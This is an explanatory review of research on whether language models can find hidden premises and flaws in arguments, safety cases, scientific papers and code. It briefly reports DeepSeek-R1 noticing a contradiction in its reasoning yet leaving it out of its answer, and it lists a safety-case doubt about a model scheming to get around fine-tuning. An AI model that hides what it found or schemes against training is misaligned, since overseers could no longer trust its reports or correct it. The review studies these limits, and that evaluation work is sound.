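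*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams then worked on the same 34 passages. The winning system had GPT-4o write eight questions for each passage, half of them based on argumentation schemes, and then pick the best three. Of its 102 questions, 69 were useful (67.6%), against 64 for the runner-up. The organisers' baselines, which simply prompted a model, scored 52.9% and 44.1%. With so few questions, the winner's five-question lead over the runner-up could easily be luck, but its lead over the baselines is larger.

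In one of the passages where these systems did worst, Hillary Clinton talks about a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, a debate moderator accuses Donald Trump of lying. The systems were supposed to challenge the moderator, but many of their questions challenged Trump instead.

Scoring the questions was also hard. The organisers' software gave each new question the label of the most similar reference question. It scored the winning system at only 50.0%, because many of that system's useful questions resembled none of the reference questions, and it would have ranked another team first. Language models were worse judges without reference questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models, and none agreed with the human labels at a kappa above 0.1, which is barely better than chance. Newer models may judge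 better, but a new safety case has no list of reference objections, so a developer should compare a model's judgements with those of experts before relying on them.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably score above 67.6%. It is unclear by how much, since several teams found that larger models helped surprisingly little.

### Noticing a flaw unprompted

In all the tests so far, the model knows that it should look for premises or objections. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested whether models object to a faulty premise when nobody has asked them to. They took 1,200 mathematics problems and put an error into each. One problem, for example, gives a library of 50 books and says that 10% of them are in German, then later says that 20% are. Fifteen models tried each problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check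 the premises for errors. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

A single instruction raised o4-mini's score from almost the lowest possible to one of the highest, so a model that scores low without such an instruction may still be able to find the error. Some models found the error while reasoning but left it out of their answers. In one problem about knitting, the text says that a girl used a quarter of a skein of yarn and also that she used 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that the two statements contradict each other, but then chose the second and did not mention the contradiction in its answer.

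Models found direct contradictions most often. They did worse when finding the contradiction took a step of inference, and worst when the error was inside a partly worked solution that they had to finish. They also missed more errors in harder mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3 reported about 48% of the errors in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. These figures measure recall on problems that contain an error, so they do not show how often a model told to check would object to a sound problem.

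*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes a test closer to the problem of unstated premises. The researchers made questions unanswerable by removing a piece of necessary information. Models trained to reason at length wrote two to four times as much as they did on ordinary questions, but the extra text did not help them identify the gap. They often noted early that something was missing, then kept guessing what the user meant. Models without this training gave shorter answers and identified the gap quickly.

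Newer models still miss many faulty premises. *RPCBench* (2026) tests 11 models on requests for recommendations that contain a flawed premise. On average, the models detected the flaw 51.5% of the time without being prompted to look for it. When a model did detect a flaw, it could usually locate it and respond sensibly, so most failures came at the detection stage. Qwen3.5-Plus had the best overall score, 0.53, which combines detecting the flaw, locating it and responding to it.

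BullshitBench, a popular test made up of questions with nonsensical premises, suggests that training can quickly change how often models accept such premises. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half of the time until the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began to reject it more than 70% of the time, but not all other companies' models did the same. The benchmark's creator, petergpt, reports in *BullshitBench v2* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly rejected the premise in 34 of 100 questions in May 2026 and partly challenged it in another 39.

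The scores come from a panel of three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*. The panel grades only what a model writes, so a model that recognises the nonsense but answers as if it made sense gets the same score as one that doesn't recognise it. A blog post, Ashita Orbis's *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, estimates that about 6% of the answers graded as accepting nonsense contain clear signs that the model had recognised it. If that is right, most of the failures are still cases where the model did not recognise the nonsense.

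### How the scores compare

| What the model has to do | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two warrants | 71.7% (Qwen3-4B, untrained) | 50% by guessing; 79.8% for people |
| Write a useful critical question | 67.6% (best team in 2025) | 52.9% for the better baseline |
| Report a faulty premise when told to check | 54% to 78% (15 models in 2025) | No baseline |
| Report a faulty premise unprompted | 4% to 41% (the same 15 models) | No baseline |

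The scores are not directly comparable, so choosing a premise may only look like the easiest task. With two options, a model that knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 72%. The tests also use different models and texts, and a "useful" question need not be about an unstated premise. The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows, where the same models worked on the same problems and did far better when told to look.

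Engineers who ask a model to find the flaws in a safety case are doing what the researchers did when they told their models to check. If they only ask it to summarise the case or draft the next section, they should not take a lack of objections as a good sign.

### From short arguments to safety cases

Even the prompted scores may overstate how well models would do on safety cases. The passages in the test of critical questions average about 740 characters, and Ryu and colleagues' arguments average 270 words. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and the evidence for a claim may be far from it. One team in the shared task noticed that its system tended to fail on long passages covering several topics.

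The tests also require little specialist knowledge. Habernal and colleagues found that people who knew more about a topic were hardly any better at choosing the warrant. Such knowledge probably matters more in a safety review. A reviewer has to know how the drone is wired, or know enough to ask, to see that the two low-battery warnings in the drone example depend on one voltage sensor.

Most of the planted errors in the mathematics problems contradict something else on the page, so a model can find them by comparing sentences. Removing a number from a problem makes it impossible to solve, which strongly hints that something is missing. But an unstated premise in a safety case may contradict nothing in the document, and the argument can read well without it. In a trial on real safety cases, a model missed defeaters aimed at implicit assumptions.

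Some differences help the model. A safety case drawn as a diagram already separates claims from evidence, so the model does not have to extract the argument from a political debate. Safety engineers can also give it design documents and accident reports, which would supply some of the knowledge that the safety case leaves out. None of these benchmarks tests how much that would help.

The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can rank premises by importance. The closest thing to such a test is in the shared task, where several systems ended by choosing three questions from a longer list. Every team that added this step reported better results, though several found that their software labelled nearly every question as useful. These systems also chose the questions most likely to challenge some argument in the passage, and a question can do that without threatening the main conclusion.

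## Trials of language models on engineering safety cases

Researchers started testing language models on the safety cases of real systems around 2024. They mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do. The trials still matter because they show how hard it is to tell whether a model has found a real weakness, a difficulty that better models do not remove.

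### The collider's safety case

Several of the trials use the same safety case, written for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, compare one of its particle beams to an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. A beam that strays from its path can damage the machine, so a protection system monitors the collider and, when it detects danger, performs a beam dump, steering the beams into a large graphite block. The parts of the protection system communicate through a signal called the beam permit. The collider may run while this signal is present, and the system must dump the beams when it disappears.

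Three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student built the safety case from public documents in about three months. They used Eliminative Argumentation, so the 506-node diagram includes the doubts they considered. CERN's experts confirmed every doubt the team had raised beyond those in the documents, and added only a handful. This makes the diagram a better reference than most for checking models' answers, but none of the trials that used it examined which doubt mattered most.

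### Matching the analysts' objections

In the CoDefeater trial, Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters. They took 61 claims and 103 defeaters from the collider's safety case, and 6 claims and 20 defeaters from a safety case their own team had recently written for a drone battery. The prompts included no other part of the argument, no description of the system and no examples. Two of the researchers then compared the model's answers with the analysts' defeaters and recorded a complete match, a partial match or no match.

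GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the defeaters in both safety cases and partially matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or 14%. The two researchers agreed closely on the matches, with a kappa of 0.81.

These figures measure recall in listing objections. Gohar and Lutz do not report precision, but they mention that some of the model's suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as a defeater about budget constraints. They also had no chance baseline, such as the number of matches with objections written for a different claim. General objections about sensors, power and communications would probably have produced quite a few such matches.

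The 17 misses say more about unstated premises. Some of them required knowledge of the system that nobody had given the model. Others challenged an assumption that the claim took for granted. Gohar and Lutz give an example about the controllers that handle the beam permit. In outline, this part of the system works as follows:

1. While the collider is safe to run, a signal at 10 MHz (ten million cycles per second) travels around two loops.
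2. If part of the system detects danger, the signal stops.
3. The controllers detect that the signal has gone from one of the loops, and the beam dump begins.

The claim is that the controllers will not trigger a beam dump unless they detect the loss of the 10 MHz permit signal. The analysts asked whether this signal was the right thing to monitor, whereas a reviewer who accepts the design will look for ways a step could fail, such as a damaged loop or a controller without power. If another signal of a similar frequency were present, the controllers could detect it in place of the permit signal and leave the beams running after the real signal had gone. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that no other signal resembles the permit signal. This assumption is easy to miss because the claim makes sense without it, and GPT-3.5 did not produce a challenge to it.

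This is weak evidence that models are worse at finding unstated premises. Gohar and Lutz looked for a pattern after seeing the misses, and they do not say how many of the 17 misses fit it. They also do not say how many of the defeaters the model matched were of this type, so its success rate on them could be anything from poor to fairly good.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 repeatedly for further defeaters to the battery's safety case. They accepted five as feasible and missing from their own list:

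- a failed component drains power
- an outside emergency forces a longer flight
- the drone misses a waypoint and has to go back
- the drone uses extra power trying to recover a lost GPS signal
- the drone has to dodge something repeatedly, for example birds that attack it (which really happens)

The five additions to the list of 20 show how incomplete an expert's answer key can be. But all five are ways for a mission to use more power than planned. A reviewer would have covered them all by naming the premise behind them, that the mission will use power at the rate the test flights did. Counting objections gives the model credit for each of the five examples but no extra credit for naming that premise.

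### Asking the developers

An objection may be good even if it matches nothing on the analysts' list, and the people who wrote the safety case are well placed to judge it. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, collected 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had generated for two industrial safety cases and took them to the developers. One case was for the collider, and the other, with 317 nodes, was for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. GPT-4 had to state what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was, and why it mattered.

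The developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk on the same project, Viger (2025) reports that about 52% of the defeaters contained concrete information on all three points. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and added about 32% of its defeaters to their arguments.

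GPT-4 rarely wrote nonsense, but only a quarter to a third of its defeaters were useful. Viger contrasts two defeaters for the cruise control. The first is that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims, which is too vague to act on. The second is that the safety case does not consider incorrect sensor inputs, which would undermine a named claim about test objectives. Viger points out that a defeater must be this informative to be useful, but that this is not enough. For example, the argument might already address the sensor problem elsewhere.

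At this precision, an engineer has to read three or four suggestions to find one worth keeping. The practitioners did not seem to mind, because the defeaters were clear and quick to review. They found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after their own first pass.

The practitioners' study also compared what people and the model found. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of the same total, both found the other 47%. This is the best evidence from these trials that a model can add to a human review. However, it comes from eight people and doesn't show how serious each defeater was, so the 23% that only people found might include the most important one.

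### How far the raters agreed

Two reviewers had rated each part of the generated defeaters: 0 if it was missing or did not follow the instructions, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to these ratings and calculated how well the reviewers agreed. These are the values of Cohen's kappa:

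| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | Collider (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is wrong | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The value of −0.02 is the most surprising, because it means that the reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, they gave these ratings:

| Rating | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
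|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 |

They gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 defeaters, so the observed agreement was 42 / 75 = 0.56. If each reviewer had distributed the same ratings at random, the expected agreement would have been

*(1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3,207 / 5,625 ≈ 0.57*

and therefore

*κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02*

The low kappa is partly due to the lopsided ratings. Nearly every rating was a 1 or a 2, and most were 2s, so two reviewers would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. But the reviewers still disagreed about 33 of the 75 defeaters, even though they rarely used the third rating.

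The two reviewers' columns in the table of ratings are nonetheless similar. One rated 73% of the reasons specific and reasonable, and the other 67%. An overall share such as Viger's 52% may therefore be roughly right, even though the reviewers disagreed about which defeaters to count. A roughly correct share is enough to compare two models, but an engineer deciding whether to act on a particular objection needs a reliable judgement of that objection.

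Reviewers agreed with each other much more in the CoDefeater trial, where they only had to decide whether two sentences made the same point. Reliable matching scores therefore don't show that the objections on the list are good.

Rohlinger and colleagues proposed an automated grader to reduce the subjectivity. They converted each defeater into numbers with BERT, the early language model also evaluated on the warrant test, and trained simple classifiers to predict the ratings. They trained the classifiers mostly on defeaters on which the reviewers agreed (32 for cruise control and 42 for the collider) and tested them on defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed about some part. The grader's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84.

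That score is less impressive than it looks because it seems to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer's. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, either rating would count as correct. The version that Rohlinger and colleagues considered best overall gave the top rating 169 times out of 184. When its ratings were compared with one reviewer's at a time, its F1 scores were only 0.43 to 0.69.

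Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the grader agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other. On the reasons in the cruise control defeaters, for example, the grader's kappas with the two reviewers were −0.09 and 0.10, no better than chance, while the kappa between the reviewers was −0.50. But the reviewers' figure was bound to be low, because the researchers had selected the test defeaters that the reviewers disagreed about.

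A better grader trained on the same kind of ratings could check that a defeater names a claim and gives a reason, and could estimate whether these reviewers would have liked it. This would help filter out the vaguest suggestions. The grader could not establish that a defeater is true or that it threatens the conclusion, because the ratings do not measure either.

### Prompts, examples and review rules

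In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) first asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about Eliminative Argumentation, such as what types of defeater exist and how to word a claim. Two researchers marked the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which Shahandashti and colleagues equate to an A.

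The model did much worse on real safety cases. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, gave it nine fragments, eight from the collider's safety case and one about air traffic control. They tried four prompts, with and without an example and with and without background information about the system. Two assessors rated the defeaters from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), with a kappa of 0.54. The averages were:

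| | No background | Background |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One example | 2.94 | 3.89 |

Lower is better, so the best prompt had an example and no background. The example paired the claim "Light turns on" with the defeater that the bulb might be defective. Adding information about the system to this prompt made the defeaters worse, which is odd because Gohar and Lutz attributed some of GPT-3.5's misses to a lack of such information and suggested supplying it. Nine fragments are too few to settle whether background information helps, and current models probably make better use of long prompts. Still, a developer should test whether extra documents help.

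The paper also lists the analysts' 20 defeaters for these fragments, which give a good idea of what counts as a correct answer. Sixteen challenge a claim directly, mostly by naming something that might break, and only two challenge a step in the reasoning. Two of the 20 are identical. In one fragment, the claim is that the protection system will pass on the loss of the beam permit in less than 100 microseconds, and one of the defeaters is that this takes 100 microseconds or more. A model can produce that defeater by negating the claim, without knowing anything about colliders. Gohar and colleagues found the same problem in other published safety cases, where several defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". Since CoDefeater also used the collider's safety case, some of GPT-3.5's matches may have been just as easy to produce.

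Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked models for a whole review, based on the four stages that the standard for Goal Structuring Notation recommends. The reviewer first works out how the argument fits together, then checks its form (for circular reasoning or claims without support, for example), then checks that it is complete and unambiguous, and finally asks whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. The researchers turned each stage into a set of rules that tell the model how to report what it finds. For the drone battery, part of a report could look like this:

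- *Issue(G2, "The battery is healthy")*
- *Description(1, G2, "The diagnostic test does not put the battery under load")*
- *Suggest(1, G2, "Add a discharge test")*

G2 is the claim's label in the diagram. This format forces the model to attach each criticism to a particular part of the argument, which prevents the vaguest complaints but may also discourage objections about anything missing from the diagram.

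Yu and colleagues tried the rules on safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could detect and describe some of the problems, but they sometimes made things up, and some of their reviews were too generic to help a developer. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

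The trial scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. None of these scores counts the flaws a review missed, so the results can show which model reviews best but not how much it overlooks. Only the last of the standard's four stages tests whether the argument's assumptions hold. The standard lists that stage as the most difficult, and it requires the most knowledge of the system. A good average across all four stages could therefore hide poor results on the one that matters most for finding a weak assumption.

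### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each doubt about a safety case is to be justified. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their version replaces the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini:

1. Each copy plays one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and gives a probability.
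2. Software calculates the average and the spread. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, each copy sees the results and makes a new estimate, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

To check the method, the researchers ran it on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They found the panel better calibrated than the site's users. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance do happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because if half the events happened, someone who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel tended to give probabilities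 closer to 50% than the users did.

The panel was also more often wrong when its members disagreed, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the result holds up, reviewers could treat wide disagreement as a reason not to trust an estimate.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight defeaters from a published safety case template, which argues that an AI model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They ran the whole process ten times. The figures below are the averages and the standard deviations between runs:

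| Defeater | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers have limited sight of how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7 |
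| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

This trial comes closer than any other here to ranking the assumptions of a safety case. The top seven estimates are within 11 points of each other, and each typically varies by 4 to 7 points between runs, so another run could easily reorder them. A regulator could learn from the table that the panel took seven doubts seriously and one less so, but not which doubt was the most serious. The low estimate for scheming also deserves an independent check, because a panel of language models is a questionable judge of whether language models scheme.

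Barrett and colleagues emphasise that the method is reproducible, which people's estimates often are not. However, 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, because they share the same training. The check on Metaculus gives only indirect support, because those forecasting questions had known answers and nobody knows the true probabilities of these defeaters.

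The ranking also uses probability alone, and the most probable doubt may not be the most damaging. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers decide which defeaters to address first by combining each one's probability with its effect on confidence in the main claim, its effect on the logic of the argument, and the effort needed to resolve it. A model's estimate would supply only one of these four inputs. Barrett and colleagues also expect further work on the safety case to reduce or eliminate most of the eight doubts.

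### NASA's critique and the replies

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA's Langley Research Center, surveyed 14 works on language models and safety cases. Six proposed generating defeaters, and eight of the 14 described a test of their idea. Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of this research had shown that the ideas worked, and that the tools should remain "experimental".

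They first object that the models may have seen the answers. Online manuals contain the answers to quizzes about notation, and many of the example safety cases came from papers published before the models' training data ended. Shahandashti and colleagues concede that this may apply to their trial, because both its safety cases were published in 2023. They argue that converting the fragments into a new format reduced the risk, though a model might still recognise the content.

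Leakage probably does not explain all of the results. Gohar and Lutz had only recently written the battery's safety case, and GPT-3.5 matched more than half of its defeaters too. GPT-4 Turbo's poor ratings on the collider also suggest that it was not repeating a published answer. But newer models are more likely to have been trained on all of these documents, so repeating the trials with a current model will require new safety cases.

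Graydon and Lehman also criticize the safety cases as small examples from academic papers, which leave out much of what certifying a real aircraft requires. They see no evidence that the models' ability extends to a full safety argument in any field. This is a little unfair to the collider's safety case, which covers a real machine and which Viger and colleagues call medium-sized by industrial standards. But GPT-3.5 received only one of its claims at a time, and the other trials used fragments. A model cannot detect that two backups depend on the same sensor unless its input covers both, so these trials could not have tested for some of the most dangerous assumptions.

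Graydon and Lehman also question whether matching a human's list of defeaters is a sign of success. They ask whether the human examples were good ones to copy, and are puzzled by studies that fault a model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters. The collider's answer key supports their doubts because it contains repeated and restated entries. Viger and colleagues largely avoid this problem by asking developers about each new defeater, but their method is affected by the low agreement between raters.

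Graydon and Lehman also suspect that researchers have confused hazards with flaws in an argument. Many published defeaters are events such as a power failure, which engineers should already look for when they analyse a system's hazards. If defeaters are mostly hazards, a model that lists them needs to be compared with existing methods of hazard analysis, in both quality and cost.

Gohar and colleagues, who wrote CoDefeater, have since drawn this distinction themselves. They explain that a fault tree, a standard tool of hazard analysis, identifies events that can contribute to a hazard, whereas a defeater targets a weakness in the argument. Their example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The argument assumes that the sensors back each other up, but if they are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors. A list of parts that might fail would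 not reveal this flaw in the reasoning. However, the five new defeaters that CoDefeater credited to GPT-3.5 were all events during a flight, so they answer the objection less well than the definition does.

Graydon and Lehman also criticize language models in general. They call the models' output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of text produced without regard for whether it is true. As an example, they show a Google AI summary that answered a question about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, with advice about masks and gloves. From this they predict that models will struggle with unusual situations and repeat the faults of their training data. This part of the critique is the most dated, because models have improved considerably since then, but the points about answer keys and small fragments apply to any model.

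The researchers who propose these tools mostly reply that people will stay in charge. Yu and colleagues want a human in the loop. Viger says that the tool should support engineers' own search for defeaters, not replace it, and that an invented objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. Graydon and Lehman answer that supervising a model is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. An engineer who reads a model's list may think less hard about what the list leaves out. Safety depends on how well the people and the model perform together, so testing the model alone is not enough.

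Viger's study is a start because it observed eight practitioners using the tool. It counted the defeaters they found and kept, but did not show whether the finished safety cases were better than those of engineers working without the tool. Gohar and colleagues propose that engineers record who or what raised each defeater, how serious it is and why they accepted or dismissed it. An auditor could then see where people had relied on a model, but Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how engineers would use the records.

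Graydon and Lehman see good reasons to think that the tools might reduce safety, or might fail to save money because the expensive part of a safety case is the thinking and automating the typing saves little. Yu and colleagues summarise this critique only as a call for more research before anyone can give a definite answer. Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if a model has learned common patterns of objection from its training data, engineers could get the same patterns more cheaply from a checklist. Barrett and colleagues have written one for AI safety cases, with questions about circular reasoning, shifting definitions and unknown attackers. None of these trials compared a model with an engineer using such a checklist.

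## Experiments with planted and known errors in papers and code

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety case, so trials on safety cases cannot show how many flaws a model missed. Researchers who work with scientific papers and code avoid this problem by planting errors in texts or collecting texts whose authors have admitted a mistake. They then know what the model should find and can measure its recall. If they also run the model on clean copies, they can estimate how often it objects to something sound.

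In a typical planted error from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers changed "a 2.25× speed-up" in a paper's abstract to 2.5× but left the figure in the results section at 2.25×.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI used planted errors in 2024 to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the process:

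1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes a description of it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the program.
4. OpenAI trains a second model to predict these rankings, and then trains the critic to write critiques that this model scores highly.

Contractors agreed more about which critiques were good when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

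CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues built a search method with an adjustable preference for longer critiques to control this tradeoff, but they did not know which balance was best.

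Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. But their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered its output, which can remove false alarms but can't recover bugs the model missed.

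Code reviewers have improved a great deal since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on 1,800 tasks built around bugs that people had verified in real software. Counting only its top five comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged into the main program and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is more relevant to safety cases because those bugs had already got past the people who approved the code.

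### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 scientific papers. The original authors had acknowledged every error, and 32 of the errors led to retractions. To score, a model had to locate an error and describe it correctly. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The models rarely found the same errors again when the researchers repeated the test eight times.

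Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026) tested newer systems on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, they report that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass and that their tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The tool splits a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results.

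Jayaram and colleagues compare these scores with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors at least once in four attempts. Google's grader was also more lenient about wording. Progress since 2025 is therefore probably smaller than the difference in scores, though finding 26 of 29 errors is still impressive. Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision for this test.

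### Finding an error and judging its seriousness

The FLAWS benchmark uses errors that undermine a paper's main claims, which makes it useful evidence about ranking. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started with papers from a leading machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant the errors:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it alters one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim.
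3. A fresh copy of the model discards errors that are invalid or too easy.
4. Another copy searches the altered paper, and the researchers discard any error it finds.

Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors were kept, and the finished benchmark has 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then had to quote up to ten passages containing the most serious errors, with the worst first. GPT-5 did best, but it included the planted error only 39.1% of the time and listed it first only 9.0% of the time. The grader checked only whether the model had quoted the right passage, so a model could score even if its objection to that passage was mistaken.

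When GPT-5 listed the planted error, it ranked that error first about 23% of the time (9.0 / 39.1). It quoted about 8.5 passages per paper, so a random order would have put the error first about 12% of the time. GPT-5's ranking was better than chance, but not good enough for a reader to rely on the first item. Some papers may also have contained a genuine error that was worse than the planted one.

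An audit of published papers gave more favourable results. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them.

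This audit casts some doubt on the 6.1% precision reported in SPOT, because SPOT counted every flag outside its list of 91 errors as false. If published papers typically contain several real mistakes, some of those flags may have been correct. Son and colleagues thought this highly unlikely after experts examined some of the models' answers.

Most of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were minor. Human reviewers considered 86 potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead readers. The checker marked 76 as substantive, including 62 (72%) of the 86 that the reviewers chose. That is encouraging, although sorting mistakes into two groups is easier than identifying the worst one.

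Models that write ordinary reviews may give serious errors little weight. In one *PaperAnchor* (2026) experiment, five numbers in a paper contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the models saw the errors and barely penalised them. However, the models may have repeated a wrong number in some of the review summaries without noticing the contradiction. Another result is stronger evidence that models penalise serious flaws lightly. When the researchers removed all the experiments and tables, Claude Opus lowered its score by only about 6 points, and the smaller Claude Haiku did not lower its score at all.

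### The benchmarks of 2026

In three benchmarks from 2026, the best systems found between 70% and about 80% of planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them with a simple prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a tool that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30.

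In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers and tested each AI reviewer on both the altered papers and clean copies. Their own tool, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine learning.

| Test | Best recall | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
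| SPOT, 29 errors in equations and proofs | 89.7% (Google's tool) | Not reported |
| FLAWS, 713 planted errors | 39.1% (GPT-5, ten passages) | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues, 90 planted errors | 60.0% (GPT-5 checker) | 17%, on published papers |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 71.6% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) | Not measured |
| Litvak, 100 planted errors | 71% (GPT-5.5) | Not measured |
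| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% (Skepthical) | 3%, on clean copies |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% (GPT-5.5) | 13%, on clean copies |

The coding agent Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it for a referee report in one sentence. The same model with the same tools found 61.0% when they gave it detailed instructions. It then also wrote and ran programs to check the numbers, which it had not done after the one-sentence request.

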